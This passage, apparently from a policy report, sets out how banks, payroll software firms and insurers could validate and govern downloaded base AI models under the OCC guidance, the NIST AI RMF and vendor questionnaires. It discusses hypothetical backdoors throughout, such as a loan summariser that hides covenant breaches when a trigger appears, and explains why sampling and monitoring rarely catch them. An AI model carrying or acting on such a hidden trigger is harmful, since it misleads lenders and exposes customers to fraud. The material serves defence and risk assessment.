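Materiality is harder to settle. The summaries would inform decisions on perhaps $15 billion of loans, so exposure is high. But the product team could argue that the model only helps with internal drafting, which is the low-risk case in the OCC's example.

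Whether that argument holds depends on how the credit officers use the summary. A missing fact may do little harm if the officer checks the summary against the file. But an officer who approves a $5 million loan after reading only the two-page summary decides without the facts the model left out. The bank's document system logs the pages that officers open, so the bank can check which is happening.

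This step doesn't require the training data. Suppose the summary doesn't mention that a borrower has breached a covenant, a condition of its loan such as a limit on total debt. The bank would face the same loss whether the model missed the breach by accident or somebody had trained it to omit such breaches.

### Conceptual soundness without the training data

The bank could ask the developers of its own scorecard why they chose each input and which loans they used to build it. For the summariser, the bank can answer such questions only about its own work. The validators can check whether the 5,000 files include enough farms or property companies, whether they cover a recession and whether the analysts' summaries were good.

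The validators know much less about the base model. Its technical report may describe the architecture and give benchmark scores, but the April guidance also lists data selection among the choices to assess, and the validators have almost nothing to go on there. Effective challenge is also weaker. The validators can persuade the bank to reject or restrict the model, but they can't make the developer explain or change a decision. A vendor questionnaire might fill some gaps, but the bank has no vendor to send it to because it downloaded the files without a contract.

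For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggested that interpretability measures, which help explain how a model reached its output, or comparisons with other models might be more practical.

Validators can change a figure in the file and check whether the summary changes with it. A base model may well have learned facts about larger borrowers from their published accounts. If the validators change a company's debt from $40 million to $55 million and the summary still gives $40 million, the model probably took the figure from its training instead of the file. They can do this for hundreds of figures without knowing what the training data contained.

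For the comparison, the bank could give the same files to two other base models and have an analyst investigate any disagreements. This should reveal many accidental flaws. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the three models may have been trained on much the same text, or one on another's outputs. Without reliable records of the models' lineage, the bank can't tell how independent they are.

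### Outcomes analysis when there is no outcome

The bank can't check a summary against loan outcomes as it would a probability of default, because a summary doesn't predict anything. It could compare the default rate on loans approved using the model's summaries with the rate on loans approved using analysts' summaries. But if bad summaries raised the default rate from 2% to 2.2%, the bank would need about 80,000 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even if every file led to a loan, that would take eight years.

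The practical approach is to compare summaries with the files. If analysts check 600 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.5%. At that rate, the chance of finding none would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. That still allows up to 100 summaries with serious errors a year, but the bank may decide that its analysts make at least as many mistakes.

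The choice of test files matters more than it would for a scorecard. The April guidance mentions out-of-sample and out-of-time testing, which use cases that the developer left out of the training data or that come from a later period. Here the bank doesn't know what was in the training data. If a borrower collapsed in 2024 and newspapers explained why, the training data of a base model trained in 2025 may include those articles. Given the borrower's file from 2023, the model might emphasise the weaknesses that turned out to matter, and the bank would overestimate its ability to spot trouble.

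The bank can avoid this problem by testing on files assembled entirely after the developer released the weights, which can't have learned from documents that did not yet exist. It would have fewer files to choose from, and they would cover only current economic conditions.

The validators should also test pairs of files that differ in one detail, such as the borrower's postcode or the nationality of its main supplier. CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive terms in prompts affected the security of the code DeepSeek generated, which gives some reason to try this test with politically sensitive borrowers.

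A backdoor could easily escape all these tests. Suppose the model leaves out covenant breaches whenever a file names a certain accounting firm, and one file in 10,000 does. A random sample of 600 has about a 6% chance of including such a file. If the firm does not exist yet, no file in the bank's archive names it, so even testing the whole archive would not reveal the backdoor.

### Monitoring the summaries in use

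Monitoring is easier with downloaded weights because they stay the same until the bank replaces them. If the summaries get worse, the cause is probably a change in the files or in the surrounding software. The bank can count how often officers correct summaries and use a program to check whether every figure in a summary also appears in the file.

But it's hard to tell when new files are unlike anything in the model's training data. A bank can compare new applicants' incomes with those in a scorecard's training data and see at once if they are unusual. For the summariser, it can compare new files only with its 5,000 fine-tuning files. The bank doesn't know whether the base model learned much about, say, shipping finance or Islamic finance, so it may discover a weakness only when the summaries go wrong.

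Occasional audits are unlikely to expose a rare trigger. The accounting firm's name would appear in about two of 20,000 files a year. If analysts check a random 2% of summaries, they have about a 4% chance each year of reviewing at least one of them.

A better option is to have a second base model check every summary against its file for missing covenants, guarantees and late payments. It might detect the omission even though nobody at the bank knew about the trigger, as long as it didn't have the same flaw. Running costs could be low at open-model prices, but staff would have to review the summaries it flagged. If it flagged 5%, they would have 1,000 to review each year, or about four per working day. They would also have to keep reviewing them carefully after months in which nearly every one turned out to be harmless.

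Even a successful check would show only that a summary had omitted a covenant breach. An analyst would probably treat the omission as an ordinary mistake unless someone recorded such omissions and noticed that several involved the same accounting firm.

### Limits on use

The agencies recognise that a bank sometimes has to use a model before it has finished validating it. The April guidance suggests then telling users about the model's limitations, restricting how they use it or monitoring it more closely. These are compensating controls, safeguards that make up for a check the bank hasn't done. The guidance treats such early use as an exception, perhaps prompted by an urgent business need. If a base model's training data is secret, the bank will never finish part of the validation, so it should plan to keep the controls permanently.

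For the summariser, the limits might be:

- The model runs without a network connection and can read only the file it is summarising.
- Every figure in a summary has a page reference, and software checks it.
- For loans above $1 million, the officer reads the covenants, guarantees and payment history in the original documents.
- Staff may not use a summary to set an interest rate or to explain a refusal to an applicant.
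- Analysts keep enough practice at writing summaries to take over if the bank has to withdraw the model.

These limits reduce the harm from both accidental flaws and backdoors, even if the bank doesn't know which it is dealing with. The page references help the bank check what the model wrote, but not find what it left out. Reading the original covenants addresses omissions, but only for large loans. Someone who knew the backdoor's trigger could apply for several loans of $900,000, so the bank would also need to limit the total it lends on summaries alone.

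Limits also make the model less useful. If officers read all 200 pages of every file, a hidden omission would do little harm, but the summaries would save almost no time. To save much time, officers have to rely on the model for something. The bank also has to make sure that staff keep following the rules, because an officer who has seen 500 accurate summaries may not bother to open the next file. The bank can check the document logs for this.

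Finally, the bank has to stop staff from using the model for other purposes without review. Another department might copy the summariser and use it on customer complaints, where none of the tests or limits would apply. The agencies advise fresh analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. This is good advice for any base model because it can do many other tasks.

### What the guidance assumes about the developer

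The April guidance attributes model risk mainly to error and misuse. A model can have poor data or wrong assumptions, and a good model can still cause losses if people apply it to the wrong problem. Validation is supposed to find "limitations and errors". These are the right things to look for in a scorecard that the bank's own staff built to predict defaults.

The agencies warned about conflicts of interest between the people who build models and the people who validate them, and effective challenge exists partly because developers tend to think well of their own work. Even an overconfident developer wants the model to succeed, however. The documentation may overstate the model's quality, but it describes the model the developer meant to build, and test results give a fair idea of how the model will later perform on similar cases.

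Someone planting a backdoor would want the model to do well in tests and fail in a case they chose, so good validation results would not rule out a backdoor. The documentation could describe the design accurately but omit the backdoor, and monitoring could show steady performance until an input contained the trigger.

The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, whatever the cause, so a loan that went bad because of a backdoor would still count. But ordinary validation methods give a bank very little chance of finding the backdoor before it causes a loss.

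A bank could instead treat deliberate tampering as a security problem, since the OCC's framework puts the integrity of data and models under cybersecurity and security staff are used to thinking about attackers. But they are less likely to know which omissions from a credit summary would help a dishonest borrower. For a model like this one, the validators and the security team should probably design some of the tests together.

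### Whether the principles are enough

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Stanley argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) that banks are still obliged to deal with the risks of generative AI, even though the guidance leaves it out.

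The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to remove SR 11-7 because it fit language models poorly and applying it rigidly was slowing down thoughtful use of them. The article says their mistake was to put nothing in its place, because examiners will still ask banks how they test generative AI and what their effective challenge is. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though it was labeled guidance. Banks may therefore be wary of treating the new guidance as optional.

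The credit-file example partly supports each side. Inventory, materiality and limits on use work well for a base model because they depend on what the bank does with it. Conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis need substitutes, which the April guidance partly provides. These substitutes are reasonably good at finding accidental flaws, so the principles are probably enough for a bank that is worried about mistakes and prepared to improvise some of the methods. Against backdoors, the bank would rely mostly on its limits on use. More detailed guidance on documentation or review schedules, like that in SR 11-7, would not have changed that.

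Banks can also use other material, including a framework for financial firms that the Treasury has backed. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining banks' AI (Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Later that month, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach from federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

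Federal examiners are asking about AI even without formal expectations. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that they had begun to raise it in routine examinations by June. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026) that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with the matter.

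It is less clear how much an examiner can do with the answers. In August the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards meant to focus criticism of banks on material financial risks instead of process and documentation (Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked regulators to scrap the new limits on examiners because of AI-related risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Under those standards, if a bank had never tested its summariser for hidden behaviour but had not lost money on it, an examiner might treat the missing tests as incomplete paperwork.

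## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, applied to a base model

The bank guidance of April 2026 leaves out generative AI, and most adopters are not banks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a more general reference, written for organisations of any size in any sector. It explicitly mentions pre-trained models, which include base models.

### The four functions

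NIST divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a company that makes payroll software has used DeepSeek-R1 since 2025 to review its programmers' code for security holes. It downloaded the weights and trained a small adapter on 3,000 of its past code reviews.

Under Govern, the company would set its policies, make someone responsible for the model and add it to an inventory. Under Map, it would write down what the reviewer is for, what it is built from and who could suffer if it failed, such as employees whose bank details leaked. Under Measure, it would test how many security holes the model catches. Under Manage, it would decide whether the model catches enough of them and plan what to do if it stops doing so.

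NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks the functions down into 72 outcomes. Most describe what an organisation should have in place, such as a way to inventory its AI systems, and few specify a test that a model could pass or fail.

The framework is voluntary, and firms may choose which of its outcomes to pursue. NIST stresses that the actions are not a checklist. It also doesn't set how much risk a firm should accept (its risk tolerance). If two companies found that their code-review models missed 12% of security holes, one could keep using its model and the other could withdraw its own, and both would be following the framework.

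NIST is revising version 1.0, but its web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, gives no date for a new version. In a notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST explains that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That would probably affect Govern 3, which concerns diverse teams, but nothing on the list concerns outside components. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, November 2026), which compares the framework with a separate set of AI controls, still uses the original 72 outcomes.

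### Outcomes for outside components

Six of the outcomes deal directly with what a firm gets from others.

| Outcome | NIST's wording | What an adopter would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.1 | "AI risks associated with third-party entities" | Write a policy on who may bring in an outside model, and which legal and technical checks come first |
| Govern 6.2 | "Contingency processes are in place" | For high-risk systems, decide in advance how to switch the model off and what will replace it |
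| Map 4.1 | "mapping AI technology and legal risks of its components" | List the base model, adapter, datasets and supporting software, with the risks of each |
| Map 4.2 | "Internal risk controls for components" | Write down which safeguard covers which component |
| Manage 3.1 | "regularly monitored" | Review outside components on a schedule, and apply and document the controls |
| Manage 3.2 | "Pre-trained models which are used for development are monitored" | Include the base model in the product's routine maintenance |

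A firm could achieve the Govern and Map outcomes without ever running the model, but they are still worth having. Under Govern 6.2, for example, DoorDash would have had to think about its six-month replacement time before it had a problem.

Manage 3.2 is the most specific to base models, but NIST leaves firms to decide what monitoring means. A firm with hosted access would mainly watch for changes the developer makes. Downloaded weights don't change, so the payroll company would instead check whether anyone has altered its copy, whether programmers still use the model for its original purpose, and whether outsiders have discovered anything new about it. The last check may be the most useful, because thousands of other people could be testing the same weights.

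NIST warned that a developer may not be transparent about how it measured risk, and that a firm deploying a pre-trained model may face risks the developer never considered. It said that everyone involved shares responsibility, but a developer that has no contract with the firm can ignore its share.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

In July 2024 NIST published a generative AI supplement to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, known as NIST AI 600-1. The supplement lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is "value chain and component integration", which covers outside components that a firm can't trace or whose supplier it didn't vet properly.

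NIST gives several reasons why this is worse for generative AI than for older systems. The training data may be too large for people to vet. Base models are so hard to train that many products depend on the same few. It can also be unclear which component caused a fault. If the payroll company's reviewer misses a security hole, the cause could be DeepSeek's training, the company's 3,000 examples or a program that cut off the end of the file before the model received it.

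The agency also included data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with training data to manipulate a model. This goes beyond the bank guidance, which attributes model risk mainly to error and misuse.

The profile contains long tables of suggested actions. An adopter with downloaded weights could carry out these:

- Record the base model, its version, its source, any digital signatures and known issues in the inventory.
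- Check the model and its supporting tools against public databases of incidents and vulnerabilities.
- Keep a list of approved models and providers.
- Carry out threat modelling, which means working out who might attack the system and how.
- Arrange red-teaming or an independent evaluation, in proportion to the risk.
- Plan a fallback and make sure staff can deactivate the model.

Several more actions come under Manage 3.1. According to myctrl.tools' reference page *Manage 3*, they include reading the model card (the developer's summary of a model), reassessing risks after fine-tuning, and testing for value chain risks such as data poisoning and malware.

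Other actions depend on access that such an adopter doesn't have. NIST suggests contract clauses that let a firm evaluate a supplier's processes, but the payroll company has no contract with DeepSeek. Another action under Manage 3.1 is to review the training data for dangerous or copyrighted material, but the company doesn't have that data. NIST accepts that not every action will suit every organisation, so the company could leave these out and still follow the profile.

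### The version for financial firms

On 19 February 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a glossary of AI terms. More than 100 financial institutions and two industry bodies, the Cyber Risk Institute and the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, helped develop the framework, according to *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein.

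KPMG explains that the framework keeps NIST's functions and categories and adds 230 control objectives, which are narrower statements of what a firm's controls should achieve. According to Lowenstein, many come with a responsible owner and the evidence an auditor would expect. A questionnaire helps a firm identify its stage of AI adoption. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* notes that the objectives are sorted by stage, so a firm can add controls as it uses AI more.

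The framework covers third-party risk. Because it follows NIST's categories, the relevant objectives are probably mainly under Govern 6, Map 4 and Manage 3.

KPMG lists SR 11-7 among the documents that informed the framework, and the framework may now be one of the main ways the older bank guidance is applied to base models. The framework is not binding either, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that it will become an important reference in bank examinations, audits and contract negotiations.

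### A Manage 3 record for one downloaded model

After a quarterly review, the payroll company's record for DeepSeek-R1 might look like this. The test results are invented.

| Item | Entry, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Source | Developer's Hugging Face page; the file's hash still matches the one in the inventory |
| Changes since last review | None to the weights or the adapter |
| Permitted use | Comments on proposed code changes. The model can't approve a change or open a network connection |
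| Documents reviewed | Model card and technical report. DeepSeek has not published the training data |
| Known issues | CrowdStrike found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when prompts contained politically sensitive terms |
| Routine test | Caught 349 of 400 known security holes, compared with 352 in June |
| Test prompted by known issue | Caught 176 of 200 holes in ordinary code and 174 when the same code contained sensitive terms |
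| Data poisoning and hidden behaviour | Not tested beyond the row above. Security team has not chosen a method |
| Other controls | A programmer approves every change; a second model reviews code that handles bank details |
| Fallback | Second model can take over within two weeks |
| Responsible person | Head of application security; next review in December |

This is a fairly good record. The drop from 352 to 349 is small enough to be random variation in the model's answers. CrowdStrike's research was about writing code, so the company sensibly tested whether the same terms affected reviewing it, and found almost no difference.

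The record in the row on hidden behaviour would satisfy Manage 3 even though nobody has looked for a backdoor, because the company monitors the model, applies controls and documents them. The row also documents a risk that the company will not or cannot measure, as NIST wants firms to do under Measure 1.1.

NIST's web page directs readers to examples of organisations using the framework. These can show that firms find it workable, but not how many firms test their base models, or how often firms keep records like this and find anything by doing so. Comparisons made on paper are even weaker evidence of testing. Saxton counts 47 of the 72 outcomes as met directly by the separate set of controls and the other 25 as met in part, but a firm could produce a similar count for its own policies without running a single test.

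### Whether any listed action would expose a backdoor

Suppose someone trained the model to ignore security holes in any file that uses one obscure software library. The inventory, the approved list and the model card would not reveal this, because they describe where the model came from and what the developer says about it.

A vulnerability database would list the backdoor if someone else had already reported it. This is an advantage of using a popular model, since one firm's discovery could protect everyone who checks the database.

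Threat modelling could help more than its place in a list of governance tasks suggests. The company might ask who would profit from a vulnerability in payroll software and how they could influence the code that the model reviews. An attacker could, for example, publish a free library and wait for a programmer to use it. The company might then test the model on code that uses many different libraries, which would have some chance of including the attacker's. Red-teamers who hadn't thought of this would probably test more obvious things.

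The action closest to a direct instruction is to test for value chain risks such as data poisoning, but it is a single line that names no method. A company could mark it complete after a month of searching for triggers or an afternoon of trying 50 strange prompts.

NIST covers attacks in more detail outside the framework. In November 2026, it released a draft classification of attacks on machine learning and ways to mitigate them, focused on agentic systems, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). It also tests some models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An adopter would need to add this kind of technical work to the framework, which mostly assigns responsibility for identifying risks.

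Assigning responsibility is still useful. If the head of application security has to write "not tested" every quarter, they may eventually ask for money to test. The company could also use the record to answer the kind of question the House chairmen asked DoorDash about tests it had not done.

But the framework could also lead firms to give backdoors a lower priority. Under Manage 1.2, firms prioritize risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". The payroll company can estimate the damage from a leak of bank details, but it has little basis for judging how likely a backdoor is and may not know of a good way to test for one. A manager could reasonably decide that the time would be better spent on ordinary mistakes. NIST does warn that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it high or low, so the company shouldn't assume a backdoor is unlikely just because it hasn't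 tested for one.

Measure 2.13, under which firms evaluate how effective their own tests are, may be the most useful outcome for this problem, even though it has nothing to do with third parties. The payroll company could have one engineer train a harmless backdoor into a copy of the model, without telling the testers what the trigger is, and see whether they find it. If they don't, a clean result on the real model would be very weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

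## Vendor questionnaires and what their answers establish

A firm that follows the NIST framework still needs facts about the base model, and the supplier is the obvious first source. A vendor questionnaire is a standard list of questions that a supplier answers, usually in a spreadsheet, before the customer commits to buying. Security teams have long used them to ask cloud companies about passwords, backups and encryption. Several organisations have now added questions about training data and models.

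### The AI-CAIQ and the controls behind it

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes cloud security guidance, publishes the AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ). The current version has 320 questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The questions follow the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 247 controls in 18 domains. A control is a measure an organisation takes to reduce a risk, such as recalculating a model file's hash whenever the file changes hands.

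The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) lists questions about each control, such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and labels the control with the relevant stage of a model's life. Adopters can do very little with a bare "yes", so the most useful part for them is the section where the supplier justifies its answers and provides evidence, such as a test report.

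The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) includes the Alliance's whole older catalogue for cloud services, so much of it concerns ordinary security. It has 21 controls on encryption keys and 18 on datacentres, but only 13 on model security. The controls that matter most for a base model appear in the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which explains how an auditor should check a developer.

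| Subject | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Document and trace its sources (DSP-20); prevent and detect poisoning (DSP-21) |
| Documentation | Write a model card or similar (MDS-03) and check that it matches the current model (MDS-05) |
| Model integrity | Compare hashes at least once a year and after any change of hands (MDS-08); sign the model (MDS-09) |
| Testing | Scan model files at each handover (MDS-02); assess the attacks each model is open to (MDS-06) |
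| Supply chain | List suppliers (STA-08) and components (STA-09); include a right to audit in service agreements (STA-11) |

For data poisoning, the Alliance gives auditors ten things to verify, including whether the developer validates its data sources, restricts who can change datasets and trains its staff to recognise poisoning. None involves running the finished model to look for behaviour that poisoned data might have caused. The checks also assume that the attacker is not the developer's own management, so a developer whose management had decided to plant a backdoor could pass all ten.

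The testing controls do involve the model itself. Under MDS-06, auditors look for red-team exercises, but the developer decides which attacks are most important to simulate.

### The FS-ISAC and Shared Assessments questionnaires

The *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) from FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about security threats, is more flexible. A firm first uses the workbook it describes to rate the planned use from 1 to 3 in five areas, such as confidential data and business resiliency. The highest rating determines how many questions the vendor gets. If an outage would be serious, the vendor gets the longest list even if the other four ratings are 1.

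The questions fall into seven categories, including model training and the vendor's own suppliers. Even the shortest list includes a question about which base model the vendor uses. That question would have been useful to ask Anysphere before the public learned what Composer 2 was built on. Questions about model validation start at the second level. The answers don't produce a risk rating, so each firm has to decide what they mean.

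Shared Assessments, an industry group, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire. According to *The AI security questionnaire, sentence-by-sentence for 2026* (Braidwood, 2026), the 2024 edition had more than 600 questions in 21 risk categories and added a section on AI based on the NIST framework. Braidwood runs GLACIS, which sells help with vendor assessments, and has also published a list of more than 80 AI-specific questions.

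Braidwood suggests scoring each answer from 0 to 4 and giving the supply chain category 15% of the total. That category has seven questions, one of them about backdoors. If the seven count equally, the backdoor question contributes about 2% of the total, so an adopter should read that answer separately instead of relying on the overall score.

### Five questions for two models

Suppose an insurer wants a base model to read claims and recommend which ones to pay without an investigation. It is choosing between a hosted model whose developer will sign a contract worth $400,000 a year and an open-weight model on Hugging Face whose developer doesn't reply to emails.

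The insurer picks five questions from published lists. The first comes from the questionnaire that the ACLU (2025), an American civil liberties organisation, wrote for its AI vendors. The third comes from *P.2.6 Confirm Integrity of AI model data* in P-SSCRM, a framework for software supply chain risk. The other three come from Braidwood.

1. What are the main sources of the training data? If this information is unavailable, why?
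2. "What controls prevent training data poisoning attacks?"
3. "How do you track the provenance of your AI models and data?"
4. "What controls protect against backdoored or trojanized models?" (A trojanized model is one that somebody has altered to hide a malicious function.)
5. "Has the system undergone AI red teaming?" If so, what did it find?

### Answers from a hosted developer

The hosted developer's answers, which are invented here, arrive after three weeks.

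The developer trained the model on public web pages, licensed text and material written by other models. It won't list the datasets because it considers them commercially confidential. The ACLU's wording required the developer to give a reason for what it left out, so the insurer can follow up with a narrower question, such as whether the data included real insurance claims. The answer would affect the choice of test cases.

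Asked about poisoning, the developer says it filters web pages, limits who can add a dataset and logs every change. The insurer could ask for an auditor's report on the access limits. But the answer doesn't show how well these measures work. A developer whose filter had missed poisoned pages would give the same answer, because it wouldn't know about them.

**Provenance.** The insurer asks whether the developer trained this model on another company's outputs, and the developer says it did not. This may be the most valuable of the five answers. The developer keeps a registry of every training run, including the data and any earlier model the run started from, so it almost certainly knows the truth, and a false answer would probably be a lie rather than a mistake.

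When asked about backdoors, the vendor replied that twelve employees can change the released weights, each change needs two approvals, and software checks the hash before the model goes into service. This is a good answer about tampering after training, but it doesn't cover anything the model learned during training. The insurer should also ask whether anyone searched the finished model for hidden behaviour, and whether the search method had ever found a backdoor planted as a test.

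The developer sends a two-page summary of red-teaming in which testers made 4,000 attempts to get instructions for weapons, fraud and self-harm, and 60 succeeded. These results give the insurer a fair idea of how easily people could misuse the model, but they don't show whether it would recommend paying every claim that mentions a particular repair garage.

These answers also go out of date. FS-ISAC describes its final report as a record of one point in time, and the developer of a hosted model can replace it the following month. The insurer could ask for notice of any change and for new answers about provenance and testing each time.

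### Public documents in place of answers

For the open-weight model, the insurer's staff have to look for the answers themselves. They would normally start with the model card, which should cover the model's purpose, performance and limits. Some developers also publish a system card, a longer document that describes the model's safety tests and safeguards.

Section names vary widely across model cards. Braidwood cites an analysis of documentation for five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards, which found 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. Staff therefore can't assume that a missing heading means missing information, and have to read the whole document.

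The best substitute for an answer about training data is the summary of training content that the EU requires even for open-weight models. The European Commission's template covers the types of data, their approximate size, the main public datasets and the web domains from which the developer took the most text. It doesn't list individual documents, so if somebody had poisoned a few pages on a large website, the summary might name the website but wouldn't help the insurer find the pages.

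Public documents seldom contain much about protection against poisoning. A technical report may describe how the developer removed duplicates and low-quality text, but that filtering serves a different purpose. For provenance, the model's page may name a parent model, but the uploader fills in that field. The staff may find only a file hash when they look for information about backdoors.

Red-teaming is often better documented. A good system card can give the insurer more detail than the hosted developer's two pages, though the developer still chose the tests and which results to publish.

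Developers scored an average of about 40 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which suggests that an adopter should expect many unanswered questions. IBM's score of 95 shows that a developer of open-weight models can answer most such questions publicly. The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, and a developer could disclose a great deal without mentioning a backdoor.

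The insurer has five answers about the hosted model and perhaps two about the open-weight one. Braidwood's scoring system gives 0 to an answer with no controls or evidence behind it and recommends rejection. Applied strictly, that would rule out many open-weight models whatever their behaviour. It would also favour the hosted model on backdoors, even though neither developer has shown that anyone looked for them. The insurer could instead run its own test for each unanswered question about behaviour, which is easier with the open-weight model because the insurer has the weights.

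The insurer could also rent the open-weight model from a hosting company, which would be willing to fill in the questionnaire, including nearly all the questions about datacentres and encryption keys. But a form that is 90% complete could still lack the answers the insurer needs most. Braidwood also warns about the reverse case, in which a vendor claims to inherit a major provider's security because it uses that provider's model.

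### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers

Some developers offer a certificate instead of detailed answers, or alongside them. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI work. To certify a developer, an outside auditor checks that it has such a system, follows it and keeps improving it. For example, the developer should have a process for assessing risks and people responsible for acting on the results.

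The certificate covers how the organisation is managed, not how a particular model behaves. If a developer's rules require a red-team report before each release, the auditor might check that the report exists and that the right manager approved it. The auditor wouldn't normally repeat the tests or judge whether they could have exposed a backdoor. The certificate can also stay valid while the developer releases several new models.

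The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* says that ISO/IEC 42001 demonstrates that the management system exists. The Alliance offers its own matrix of controls as an extension to the standard. Bregkou finds no gap with the standard for 145 of the matrix's 247 controls, a partial gap for 97 and a full gap for five. The overlap should save a certified developer some work, but Bregkou's count compares only written requirements.

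The Alliance's assurance programme, STAR for AI, has two levels. At Level 1 the developer publishes its AI-CAIQ answers without an outside audit, although it can have software validate them. At Level 2 an independent auditor assesses the developer. The results go into a public registry, which an adopter can search before sending any questions.

The registry has been of limited help with two of the largest developers. In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) showed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from October 2025 but no AI-CAIQ. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), last updated in June 2025, showed a self-assessment on the older cloud questionnaire. OpenAI could not have earned a STAR for AI listing by that update because the Alliance launched the program four months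 later. Both companies may give customers more information privately, but neither entry contained answers about training data.

Certificates for products built on someone else's model have another weakness. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, includes a review of the model card among its requirements for AI systems. A vendor could meet that requirement by reading the same incomplete card the adopter has already read.

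### How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

The adopter's own test is usually the best evidence of how a particular model behaves, followed by an outside audit, a certificate and the developer's statement. But the adopter's tests are the weakest of the four as evidence of the model's history, such as where the training data came from.

| Evidence | On the model's behaviour | On how the developer made it |
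|---|---|---|
| Adopter's own test | Strong for the inputs and version tested | Very weak |
| Outside audit | Strong if auditors tested this version and chose the tests | Strong if they saw the training records |
| Certificate | Weak | Moderate evidence that procedures exist and staff follow them |
| Developer's statement | Weak unless it comes with results that others can reproduce | Often the only evidence; stronger if the contract makes the developer liable |

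The order can change in individual cases. If a developer says it tested this version on 5,000 insurance claims and hands over the claims and results, the insurer has better evidence than a certificate would provide. An outside audit can range from a week with the training logs to an afternoon with the policy documents, so the insurer should ask what the auditors had access to.

### Dishonest developers and unknown flaws

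The main objection to questionnaires is that the answers depend on what the developer knows and is willing to admit. If the insurer asks whether the model contains a backdoor, a developer with a clean model would say no, but so would one that hadn't noticed poisoned data or one that had planted the backdoor itself.

A vendor's answer is evidence about a backdoor only if how likely the vendor is to give it depends on whether the backdoor exists. If the vendor would always answer "no", whether or not there is a backdoor, the insurer should be exactly as worried after reading the answer as before. Asking 320 questions doesn't solve this, because a careful liar can answer all of them consistently.

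A false answer on a vendor questionnaire may be an honest mistake. In a large company, the person filling in the form is likely to work in security or sales and may know little about what the training team did.

An insurer can make a false answer expensive by turning important answers into warranties, which are contractual promises that a statement is true. The insurer might ask the developer to warrant that it has not knowingly trained the model to behave differently in response to an undisclosed trigger, and that it will report any such behaviour it discovers. An executive who would approve a vague answer on a form may want to check the facts before signing a warranty.

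Warranties have several limits, though. Many contracts include a clause that excludes earlier statements, so the insurer may need to attach the questionnaire to the contract for the answers to be binding. The word "knowingly" excludes flaws that were accidental or planted by an outsider. Contracts also commonly cap what a supplier has to pay. If the cap were one year's fees, the insurer could recover at most $400,000, even if the model had approved $6 million of fraudulent claims. The cap may not apply to deliberate fraud, but the insurer would have to prove it, and a model might approve bad claims only because it is inaccurate.

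Above all, the insurer has to discover that the answer was false. A warranty provides no remedy for a backdoor that nobody finds, and it deters a developer only to the extent that the developer expects to be caught.

Audit rights can make discovery more likely. Under STA-11, a service agreement should include a right to audit and to third-party assessment. The insurer would want access to records of training data and changes to the weights, or at least an independent auditor with that access, because a right to inspect datacentre security wouldn't help here. A customer paying $400,000 a year may not have enough bargaining power to get this, but a group of insurers using the same model might.

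The other reply is that questionnaires are better at finding missing controls than at finding backdoors. Developers have less reason to hide a missing control, particularly if they hadn't realised they should have it. Suppose 20 out of 100 developers have no control over who can change their training data, and half of those admit it. An adopter that rejects those ten is left with 90 developers, of which ten, or 11%, have the weakness. That is a useful reduction from 20%, even though half of the developers without the control gave a false answer.

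Questionnaires also help prevent some backdoors. If one employee can add documents to the training data without anyone noticing, so can an intruder with that employee's password. A developer that fixes this after a customer asks about it makes it harder for either of them to plant a backdoor, but no harder for its own management to do so.

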